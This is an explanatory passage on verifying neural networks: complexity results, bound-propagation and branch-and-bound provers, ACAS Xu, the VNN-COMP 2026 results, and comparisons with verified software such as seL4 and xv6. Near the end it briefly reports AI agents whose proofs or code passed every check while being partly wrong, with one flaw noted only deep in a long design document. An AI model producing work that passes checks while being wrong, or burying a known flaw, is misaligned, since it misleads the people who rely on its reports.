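The older aviation networks used the hyperbolic tangent, which has no on/off patterns. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), Isac, Zohar and colleagues proved that exact verification of such networks is decidable only if an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether such an algorithm exists, and the question was still open when the paper was written.

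This matters less in practice than it seems. If engineers keep refining Zakrzewski's grid, they will eventually prove any output bound that holds with some margin and find a violation of any bound that fails. The method can run forever only when the output's maximum exactly equals the limit. With a small tolerance, the problem is decidable, and Isac and colleagues classify it as NP-complete, like the verification of ReLU networks.

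Recurrent networks bring loops back when their input can be any length. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the 1990s that recurrent networks with exact arithmetic can simulate any computer program, so verifying such networks is undecidable in general.

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, process a text of fixed length without loops. But they multiply values that both depend on the input, and they use exponentials, so the problem remains nonlinear even after fixing which of their ReLUs are on or off. When a transformer generates text, each output becomes part of the next input, which creates a loop.

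### Programs without loops

Rather than an unrestricted program, a fairer comparison for a feedforward network is a program without loops that works on 32-bit integers. Such a program has finitely many possible inputs, so a computer could in principle try them all, which makes verification decidable.

Verifying such programs is also NP-complete. It is in NP because a violating input is a short certificate that we can check by running the program. It is at least as hard as 3-SAT because a program can evaluate a 3-SAT formula directly with "and", "or" and "not".

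Manino and colleagues wrote neural networks as ordinary C programs. Verifying C programs is undecidable in general, but it is decidable for all of theirs because those programs have no unbounded loops. The same would be true of handwritten code with the same structure. Engineers can also avoid unbounded loops in conventional software, but they have to follow a rule to do it, whereas a feedforward network's structure guarantees it.

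Sälzer and Lange note that whether an ordinary program can reach a bad state depends on the length of its run. A network without loops has a run of fixed length, but it is still difficult to verify because the prover has to search a continuous space of inputs.

### Small networks and large tables

A simple structure does not guarantee an easy check, as comparing a neural network with a look-up table shows. A prover can find the table's range by reading its entries, which takes work that grows only in proportion to the table's size. A network that replaces the table may be far smaller, but the prover has to search for its highest output.

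Sälzer and Lange's construction turns a formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses into a network with one layer of 300 ReLUs. A table of the network's outputs when every input is 0 or 1 would have 2⁵⁰ entries, or about 10¹⁵. Finding the maximum in the table is simple in principle, but at 20 million entries a second it would take almost two years. The network takes little storage, but finding its maximum may take a similarly long search in the worst case.

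Zakrzewski's grid method has the same trade-off. The network is far smaller than the table it replaces, but a grid with the same spacing as the table has as many test points as the table has entries. The network therefore saves memory on the aircraft but saves no work in this kind of check. A method that uses the network's structure may do better, but because the problem is NP-complete, nobody knows a method that is fast for every network.

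### Worst cases and trained networks

NP-completeness is about the hardest networks of each size. The networks in the proof encode logic puzzles, and a network trained to follow a smooth fuel table may be very different from them.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that some networks remain hard to verify after random noise is added to every weight and constant, assuming NP-complete problems have no fast randomised algorithms. Under that assumption, the hard cases do not all depend on exact coincidences between weights, which training would hardly ever produce. The proof starts from logical formulas for which either some assignment satisfies every clause or every assignment violates at least a tenth of them. The gap in the network's output between these two cases grows with the number of clauses, so a small, fixed amount of noise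 almost never changes the answer. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are among the hard cases.

A prover may also do better than the worst case, because many ReLUs never switch over a limited range of inputs. The one in the toy network max(0, 2x + 1), for example, stays on for all x between 0 and 1. If 280 of a network's 300 ReLUs were fixed, about a million patterns would remain instead of 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues found that their solver could ignore many ReLUs on the ACAS Xu networks and only occasionally had to try both settings of one.

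Other NP-complete problems show a similar difference between the worst case and a particular case. Eurasia Review describes a search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route in March 2003, and anyone with the map data could check its length. Proving that no shorter route existed took until May 2004 and used the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on a single machine.

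## How far do automatic provers get on real networks?

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best automatic prover settled 94 per cent of the questions in the main track. Many of these networks have far too many ReLUs to try every on/off pattern. The leading provers instead start with limits on the output that are quick to compute, and divide the problem into cases only where those limits are too loose.

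### Three ways to bound a small network

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Its two hidden units compute

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

and its output is y = h₁ + h₂. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1. It holds, because y is simply the distance between the two inputs, but a prover has to establish this from the formulas.

Interval arithmetic passes a lowest and a highest possible value through each layer. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU returns a value between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is sound but too loose to prove the property. The two units can never both return 1 because they depend on the same difference, but interval arithmetic does not track that dependence.

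Linear bound propagation keeps track of that connection by bounding each unit with a formula in the inputs. As s rises from −1 to 1, ReLU(s) stays at 0 until s = 0 and then climbs to 1. A straight line between the two ends of this graph never falls below it:

ReLU(s) ≤ (s + 1)/2.

Using this line for both units gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, which proves the property. For a sum s that ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line is u(s − l)/(u − l). The lower line can be any line through zero with a slope from 0 to 1, and the best provers adjust these slopes to tighten the final bound.

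Splitting into cases also gives the exact answer. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit returns 0 and the output is x₁ − x₂. Linear programming gives a maximum of 1, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the output is x₂ − x₁, and the maximum is again 1. The two cases cover every input, so the maximum output is exactly 1.

### Branch and bound

Straight-line bounds are quick to compute but often too loose. Splitting eventually gives an exact answer, but each ReLU can double the number of cases. Branch and bound combines the two methods.

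A harder property to prove about the same network is that y + x₁ + x₂ never exceeds 2. The straight lines show only that y ≤ 1, which allows a total of 3 when both inputs are 1. The prover therefore splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂. In the half where x₁ ≥ x₂, the total is (x₁ − x₂) + x₁ + x₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2. In the other half it is 2x₂, which is also at most 2, so one split is enough to prove the property.

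On a larger network, a typical prover proceeds as follows:

1. Run the network on promising inputs to look for a counterexample, for instance by repeatedly moving the input in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation.
2. Compute straight-line bounds for the whole input region. If they satisfy the property, the proof is finished.
3. Otherwise, choose a ReLU that could be on or off and create a subproblem for each setting. If the network has few inputs, it may be better to cut the range of an input in half instead.
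4. Compute the bounds again for each subproblem. They are usually tighter, because the chosen ReLU no longer needs an approximation and its setting may determine others. Discard every subproblem whose bounds satisfy the property.
5. Continue until no subproblem remains, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

Discarding a subproblem early saves a lot of work. In a network with 300 ReLUs, a subproblem that fixes 20 of them still contains up to 2²⁸⁰ patterns, and one successful bound rules out all of them. The method is complete if, once every ReLU is fixed, it solves the remaining linear problems exactly.

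The method suits graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many similar calculations at once. Computing the bounds mostly involves multiplying by weight matrices, as running the network does. The subproblems share the same weights and are independent, so a GPU can process large batches of them together. Linear programming is harder to speed up this way because each step of a solver usually depends on the one before. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, therefore includes the chosen ReLU settings in the bound calculation instead of solving a linear program for every subproblem.

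### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Before 2017, specialised provers could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues then built a solver called Reluplex and tried it on an early prototype of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system.

The developers of ACAS Xu first stored its advice in a look-up table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it into certified aircraft hardware. They replaced the table with 45 networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and it has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Earlier certification work included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

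Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, lets them disagree temporarily, and repairs the mismatches one at a time. It splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. In a trial of eight simple problems with a four-hour limit on each, Reluplex solved all eight, while the best general-purpose solver solved three.

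Katz and colleagues then tested ten properties, some on a single network and others on up to 45. Of the 171 questions, Reluplex proved that the property held in 130, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on five. The 166 answers took about ten days of running time. Nearly half of that was spent on the first property, which limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow. Proving it on 41 networks took about 1.5 million splits, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ patterns of a single network.

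Some counterexamples revealed a problem with the property rather than the network. The second property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advice in similar conditions, and 35 of the 36 networks tested violated it. The networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, which turned out to be acceptable. The eighth property exposed a real fault, an input on which a network's advice was inconsistent with the table. Signs of this fault had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

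The size of the input region also mattered. Katz and colleagues tested local robustness around five input points for one network. For one point, the proof took six seconds when each input value could vary by 0.01 and about four hours when each could vary by 0.1.

Reluplex was sound in theory, but its implementation used floating-point arithmetic for speed. It checked the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it grew too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

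The same 45 networks are now a benchmark in VNN-COMP, where provers answer in seconds what took Reluplex hours or days:

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | VNN-COMP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit if the intruder is distant and slow | Proved on 41 networks in 110 hours; timed out on 4 | PyRAT proved it on all 45, in under 3 seconds each |
| 6. The advice is "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away | Proved in 50 hours | Vibecheck proved it in 8.4 seconds |
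| 7. The network never advises a strong turn if vertical separation is large | Timed out | α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.4 seconds |
| 8. After "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" if vertical separation is large | Counterexample in 11 hours | α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.3 seconds |

The 2026 times exclude each program's startup time, which is 7.5 seconds for PyRAT. The benchmark now has 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds each. PyRAT, Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN each answered all of them, producing 139 proofs and finding 47 counterexamples.

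Better hardware explains part of the improvement, but a GPU is not essential on networks this small. The prover nnenum, run without a GPU, gave 183 correct answers and one wrong one. Splitting makes a larger difference. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that computes straight-line bounds but never splits, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

### How the 2026 competition worked

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. Researchers propose benchmarks, which are sets of related questions, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The main track in 2026 contained the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, with 467 networks and 3,373 questions. The organisers ran 13 tools on rented cloud computers of equal cost.

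A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for running out of time or answering "unknown", and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. A guess therefore raised the expected score only if it had more than a 15 in 16 chance of being right. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, which gave a benchmark of 12 questions the same weight as one of 1,080.

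| Rank | Tool | Score | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
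| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

Some tools entered only about half of the benchmarks, which lowers their totals. α,β-CROWN also answered all 245 questions in a smaller extended track.

Vibecheck came second, although two researchers built it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. A prover is itself conventional software and may contain mistakes, whether a person or an AI writes it.

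### Wrong answers and unchecked proofs

Ladner and colleagues counted missing or invalid counterexamples as wrong answers along with false proofs, so not every wrong answer is a false proof. Agate's poor result came partly from a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples it reported. NeuralSAT made 86 of its 94 errors, and nnenum 54 of its 58, on a single sentence-classification benchmark.

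SobolBox made only two errors, but its method is unsound because it can miss a violation. It estimates the range of the output by sampling and searching, and reports that a property holds if the estimated range satisfies it. Across two benchmarks, it answered all 92 questions correctly.

The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, except in borderline cases that depend on numerical tolerance. They have no similar check for a proof, so a tool that wrongly reports that a property holds loses points only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

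On one image classification benchmark, ACT reported that all 200 properties held and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The designers had removed most properties with known counterexamples, so false proofs would be hard to detect. Because ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, its result is weak evidence that all 200 properties hold.

Two other benchmarks test whether the provers give correct answers. SAT ReLU turns 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into networks, much like the construction in the proof of NP-completeness, and its designer knows the right answers in advance. Four tools answered all 100 questions correctly, while CORA gave one wrong answer and SuperSimple gave 14. SoundnessBench, proposed by the developers of α,β-CROWN, contains counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN made its only error on this benchmark.

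### What the provers proved

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on every benchmark in the main track. A question counts as solved if the tool gave a correct proof or counterexample. A dash marks the two benchmarks for which Ladner and colleagues give no clear network size.

| Benchmark | Weights and constants | Property | Average time limit, minutes | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (images) | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness | 1.7 | 61.5% |
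| Challenging Certified Training (images) | – | Local robustness | 6 | 63.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | Local robustness | 1.7 | 80.0% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | Local robustness | 8 | 80.0% |
| CORA (digits and other images) | 0.6–1.1 million | Local robustness | 0.5 | 84.4% |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | Local robustness | 1.7 | 88.5% |
| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | Local robustness to changes in one or more pixels | 20 | 100% |
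| YOLO (object detection) | – | At least one predicted box still identifies the object | 5 | 91.7% |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 0.5–7.4 million | Tiny camera movements do not change the class | 3.5 | 99.0% |
| Dist Shift (digits) | 0.3–0.9 million | Slanting one image does not change its class | 5 | 100% |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | One sentence and its rewordings get the right class | 0.3 | 100% |
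| ml4acopf (power grids) | 4,000–680,000 | Predictions near one load pattern violate grid limits only slightly | 10 | 98.6% |
| Collins RUL (aircraft component wear) | 60,000–262,000 | Local robustness, local monotonicity and expected output ranges | 5.8 | 100% |
| cGAN (generated road scenes) | 0.5–68 million | The distance in the image matches the requested one | 17 | 95.2% |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | Ten rules about scores and advice | 1.9 | 100% |
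| ReluSplitter | 13,000–625,000 | Properties from older benchmarks, on rewritten networks | 3 | 100% |
| NN4Sys (databases, video streaming) | 33,000–37 million | Error limits and monotonicity | 1.9 | 100% |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 203,000 | Output stays close to a linear model | 15 | 100% |
| LSNC (drone control) | 275 | Stability in randomly chosen sets of states | 0.5 | 100% |
| cersyve (control tasks) | 1,000–4,000 | A safety condition holds throughout the state space | 1.5 | 100% |
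| TLL Verify Bench | 17,000–67 million | A random output limit holds over the whole input range | 10 | 100% |
| MalBeWare (malware) | 0.1–1.5 million | Not described | 1.7 | 100% |
| SAT ReLU | 100–35,000 | Encoded 3-SAT formulas | 1.7 | 100% |
| SoundnessBench | 1.7 million | Artificial properties with hidden counterexamples | 2.5 | 98.3% |

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every question about VGGNet16, which has 138 million weights and constants, but fewer than two-thirds of those about vision transformers, which have fewer than 80,000. Some of the VGGNet16 questions allow only one pixel to change, while the transformer questions allow every pixel to change and involve nonlinear functions other than ReLU.

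The percentages also depend on how the designers chose the questions. For the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT benchmarks, they removed images that a simple bound calculation could verify. On traffic signs, α,β-CROWN's 80 per cent were all counterexamples, and no tool proved any property.

In more than half of the benchmarks, the property to be proved concerns a small region around one input. Such proofs can show how often a classifier is robust on a set of test images, but they do not cover all the images it will process in use.

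Other benchmarks cover wider ranges of inputs but check only a few properties. The ten ACAS Xu properties, for example, do not require the networks to match the table they replace, even though that table could serve as a reference function. A network could satisfy all ten and still give different advice from the table in situations the properties do not cover.

A few benchmarks come closer to what Albarghouthi calls functional correctness, meaning that a program faithfully computes a defined mathematical function. Some NN4Sys networks predict where a record is stored in a database. The correct position is known, so a bound on the prediction error limits how far the network can be from the right answer. LinearizeNN compares a network with a linear model, but researchers derived that model from the network itself, so a close match does not show that the aircraft steers correctly.

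### Training networks that are easier to verify

Engineers can make proofs easier by changing how they train a network. Certified training rewards the right answer on each example, as ordinary training does. It also computes bounds on the network's output over a small region around the example, often by interval arithmetic, and penalises the network if those bounds allow a wrong answer. The resulting network tends to have tighter bounds, so a prover needs fewer splits.

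Training based on intervals may reject weights that would work well. The toy network's output never exceeds 1, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2, so this training would penalise the network for outputs it never produces.

The Challenging Certified Training benchmark shows the effect on accuracy. Its designer trained six image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on each with 10,000 test images, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. The permitted change applies to every pixel and is measured on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

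| Images | Permitted change | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

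Training the standard CIFAR-10 network for a permitted change of 8 instead of 2 lowers its ordinary accuracy by 26 percentage points, and the prover then confirms robustness for only about a third of the images.

Wider networks are slightly more accurate but can be harder to verify. With a permitted change of 2, the prover proves fewer images robust for the wide CIFAR-10 network than for the standard one, and leaves more than twice as many undecided. If all the undecided images were robust, the wide network would score 74.6 per cent and the standard one 72.6. The wide network's lower proved score may therefore reflect the limits of the prover.

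Across all six networks, α,β-CROWN left about 5 per cent of the 60,000 questions undecided. It solved only 63 per cent of the competition benchmark because that benchmark is designed to include many of the slowest questions.

How a network represents a function also affects how hard it is to verify. The ReluSplitter program rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more ReLUs that could be on or off. On a benchmark of 120 questions about networks rewritten this way, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all of them, but PyRAT solved 78 per cent and Bright 68 per cent.

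Engineers can also choose a simpler architecture from the start. The networks in the ViT benchmark, for example, have only two or three layers and replace one of the transformer's usual operations with another. They classify only 60 to 62 per cent of their test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN still left 77 of the 200 questions about them unresolved.

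## How do these proofs compare with proofs of conventional software?

The strongest proofs about conventional software show that a whole program follows a complete specification, which covers far more behaviour than the usual network proof that an output stays within limits. These software proofs used to take years of expert work, but AI systems have recently reduced that work. Software proofs also tend to be about the code itself, while most network proofs are about an idealised formula.

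### Three proofs about software

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of the system with unlimited access to the hardware. A fault there can undermine every other program on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its C code always follows an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel must do. It follows that the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and that no program can subvert it with malformed requests.

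Klein and colleagues first proved that a detailed design follows the abstract specification, and then that the C code follows the design. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware and 600 lines of assembly code were correct, and their proof does not cover the 1,200 lines of C that start the system.

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the programs it produces behave as their source code prescribes. It therefore addresses one of the assumptions behind the seL4 proof, that the compiler is correct. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), about 6,000 of CompCert's 42,000 lines are the compiler, 4,000 define what programs in each language mean, and 32,000 are the proof. Xavier Leroy, who led the project, estimated in 2009 that the work had taken about three person-years.

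Astrée works more like a network prover. It computes limits on the values of a program's variables without a handwritten proof. In 2003 it proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of C, was free of run-time errors such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow and out-of-bounds array access. This took about 80 minutes on an ordinary PC, although the developers had first tailored the tool to this kind of code. The property is narrow, because a program without run-time errors can still move the wrong control surface.

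The same property is easy to prove for a feedforward ReLU network because the network contains no division, the memory locations it reads do not depend on its input, and interval arithmetic can usually rule out overflow. The argument from the 1990s is right about this kind of property, but it has little bearing on whether the network's answers are correct.

### Specifications, modules and invariants

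Much of the work that made seL4 provable came before the proof. The team wrote the abstract specification in about four person-months and spent about two person-years on a prototype in Haskell, which is easier to reason about than C. Writing the final C code then took only about two person-months.

The proof also follows the program's division into functions. Each function has its own precondition and postcondition. Once someone has proved that a function meets them, the proof of any code that calls it can rely on the postcondition and ignore the function's inner workings.

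The hardest part was finding invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every operation. For example, if one object in seL4 refers to another, the kernel can always trace the second back to the first. It uses this to find and remove every remaining reference to an object before deleting it. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, which took about 80 per cent of the effort in the first of the two steps.

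Invariants take a lot of work to prove because any operation in the kernel might break them, even one unrelated to the data in question. A feedforward network has no shared memory for one calculation to corrupt, so verifying it avoids this work. This advantage helps explain why network provers can run without human help.

Unlike conventional software, a trained network has no parts with a stated purpose. Engineers choose the number of layers and units, but training determines what each unit computes, so nobody can write a useful postcondition for an individual unit. A prover calculates limits on each unit's value, but these describe only how large the value can get, and they tend to become looser from layer to layer. Engineers can divide a task among networks, as the developers of ACAS Xu did with 45 of them, but the prover still has to deal with all 300 ReLUs in each network together.

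This matters most when a proof gets stuck. The seL4 team could look for another invariant, correct the specification or rewrite the code. While proving the C code correct, the team found 144 defects, many of them simple mistakes such as typos, and made 54 other changes just to make the proof easier. Someone whose network proof gets stuck has no line of code to correct, but can split the proof into more cases or retrain the network.

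### What AI has done to the cost

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. Nine went into tools and libraries and 11 into verifying the kernel itself, which had taken only 2.2 person-years to design and write. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) puts the cost at about $350 per line of code and describes this as too high for most systems. It also reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, which favours building systems from small modules with simple specifications.

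Changes could also take a lot of work. A small new feature took less than a week to re-verify, but adding a new kind of permission for replying to messages invalidated several invariants, and updating the proof took about a person-year.

In 2026, AI agents did comparable work in months. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a proof about xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used for teaching. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, and the proof, which Claude Code wrote, has about 1.6 million lines. The project took two researchers 102 days. They spent less than $3,000 on Claude Code subscriptions and also rented several computers.

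This proof goes further than the original seL4 proof in some respects. It covers a kernel running on several processor cores, and it starts from the compiled bytes, so it does not rely on the compiler being correct. It includes a theorem that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few specified error messages. The proof is weaker in other respects. The theorem does not guarantee that the system will print anything, or rule out one process leaking data to another. The work uncovered ten bugs in the kernel and one in a user program.

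AI also reduced the work of updating proofs after code changes. Any edit to the xv6 source code moves addresses in the compiled program and breaks many proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich measured 25 such updates. The median update took 35 minutes of the AI's time and two prompts, and the slowest took about 12 hours.

Other projects have had similar results. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) describes using Claude Code to verify one step of the CertiCoq compiler. Claude Code wrote about 7,800 lines of proof in roughly 96 hours, whereas human experts had needed several months for a closely related step. The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because it used the experts' proof as a template. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that general coding agents outperform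 more elaborate systems designed for writing proofs.

The proofs are written in languages such as Rocq, whose small checking program confirms every step, so nobody has to trust the AI. People still have to check that the theorem is the one they want. Near the end of the xv6 project, the researchers found that their crash-recovery theorem was worthless because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had noted this in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes similar failures in security software that AI agents wrote and proved. One encoder passed every check but was correct for only one of its possible settings.

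Kaashoek and Zeldovich also found that the agents were poor at choosing abstractions. When verifying the file system, an agent wrote specifications in terms of raw disk blocks that became too long and fragile to use. It finished the proofs only after the researchers made it reason about files and directories. Although the AI did most of the labour, people supplied the kind of structure that had made seL4 provable.

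The table sets these proofs beside the proof of one ACAS Xu property from the 2026 competition.

| System | Property | Size of system | Lines of written proof | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A340 flight control, 2003 | No run-time errors | 132,000 lines of C | None | About 80 minutes of computing |
| CompCert, 2009 | Compiled programs behave like their source code | 6,000 lines | 32,000 | About 3 person-years |
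| seL4, 2009 | The C code follows a full specification | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000, with libraries | About 20 person-years |
| xv6, 2026 | The compiled kernel keeps its invariants, and the console shows only permitted output | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 1.6 million | 102 days for two people with AI agents |
| One ACAS Xu network, 2026 | One score stays below a limit | 13,000 weights and constants | None | Under 3 seconds of computing |

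Proving a property of a network still takes far less effort than proving one of conventional software, but each proof establishes much less. AI has narrowed the gap in effort by making software proofs easier. It helps less with networks, because their proofs were already automatic and the main obstacle is the number of cases. AI can help to build better provers, as Vibecheck's second place in the competition suggests, but it cannot rely on people to supply the structure that a network lacks.

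### A proof about the wrong numbers

The seL4 proof is about C source code, and the xv6 proof is about compiled bytes. Most network proofs are further removed from the running system. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a prover usually reads a translation of the network into ONNX, a file format with no formal definition of what its operations compute. For example, the official description of convolution, a basic operation in image networks, is a single sentence.

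Most provers also ignore rounding. The 32-bit format that most networks use has 24 binary digits of precision, so near 100 million it can represent only every eighth whole number. Suppose a unit has to add three terms,

100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + x,

where x lies between 0.5 and 1. The exact sum is x, so a prover can correctly conclude that it is at least 0.5. A computer that adds the terms from left to right also gets x. But a computer that first adds x to 100,000,000 rounds the result back to 100,000,000, and the final answer is 0. Both orders are legitimate ways to compute the same sum, and different processors and software libraries may choose different ones.

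Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that smaller errors can also invalidate a proof. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), they adjusted an image's brightness until the network only just passed a complete prover's robustness check, leaving a margin so small that rounding could erase it. They then made small changes to the pixels and found images within the permitted distance that the running network misclassified. They also constructed a network for which an incomplete prover produced a false proof.

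A prover can allow for its own rounding errors by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity argued in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that this is not enough. The limits are sound for the exact output, but the deployed network's output may lie outside them, as the 0 does in the example above. Szász and his colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the order or precision of the computer's arithmetic, and every prover they tested gave wrong results on these networks.

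Both attacks rely on deliberately chosen inputs or weights, so they prove that the guarantees can fail but do not show how often rounding matters in ordinary networks. Manino and colleagues translated networks from two older competition benchmarks into C and reran the known counterexamples. At least one counterexample still worked for 206 of the 208 false properties. This suggests that rounding rarely changes the answer, but the test covered only properties that were already false, so it could not measure how many true properties become false in the C version.

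### A new rule for borderline counterexamples

Rounding also makes it hard to judge a competition between provers. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem being solved. If a property requires an output below 1 and the true maximum is 0.99999, the property holds, but a small tolerance makes it appear to fail. One tool could then earn points for proving the property and another for a counterexample to it.

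The organisers tightened the rule in 2026. The input must now satisfy the precondition exactly, and they run it through a fixed version of the network software on an ordinary processor. There are two ways to earn full points:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points.
- If the output violates the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still earns full points, but tools that claimed a proof lose nothing.

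This rule stops a tolerance from overturning a correct proof. But the reference software rounds too, so a borderline counterexample could be valid on one computer and invalid on another. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule makes the results reproducible but doesn't define validity in a way that holds on every machine.

### Verifying the code that runs

The most direct solution is to verify the program itself. Automatic verifiers for C already model floating-point arithmetic bit by bit, so engineers could translate a network into C and run them on it. *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on 607 properties, including properties of 32 networks. All six verifiers gave many wrong answers, probably in part because they did not fully support mathematical functions such as the exponential.

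Manino and colleagues later expanded the benchmark to 912 programs, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 weights and constants. About half of the properties are true. The researchers knew most of the answers in advance because they had either designed the program to have that answer or tried every possible 32-bit input. They gave eight verifiers up to 15 minutes of processor time per program. In the table, a false alarm means the verifier reported a violation of a true property, and a false proof means it declared a false property true.

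| Verifier | Correct | False alarms | False proofs | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, a verifier answered 11 per cent of the questions correctly and 3 per cent incorrectly. Size was the main difficulty. The average verifier solved 42 per cent of the problems about single layers with at most ten inputs, 3 per cent of those about control networks from VNN-COMP, and none of those about networks that estimate probabilities. The networks in the last two groups have at most a few hundred units per layer, while specialised network provers handle some networks with millions of weights.

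Supplying the verifiers with C code for the missing mathematical functions reduced the wrong answers from CBMC and Pinaka, but it also gave the tools more code to analyse, and several reached fewer verdicts. Progress has also been uneven. ESBMC's correct answers rose from 162 in the 2024 version to 231 in the 2025 version, then fell to 114 in the 2026 version. The 2025 version also gave ten wrong answers, while the 2026 version gave none. Earlier versions had given up to 295 wrong answers because of a bug that nobody noticed until the first benchmark appeared.

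Engineers therefore have to choose between tools that handle large networks but don't model the computer's arithmetic, and tools that model it but handle only small networks. A third approach would be to split the work. The code that runs a network is small and generic, so people or AI agents could try to prove once that it computes the network's formula to within a stated rounding error. A network prover could then prove that the formula satisfies the property by a margin at least as large as that error. The error limit would have to depend on the size of the weights, as the example with 100 million shows, and it would apply only to the order of operations that the code uses.

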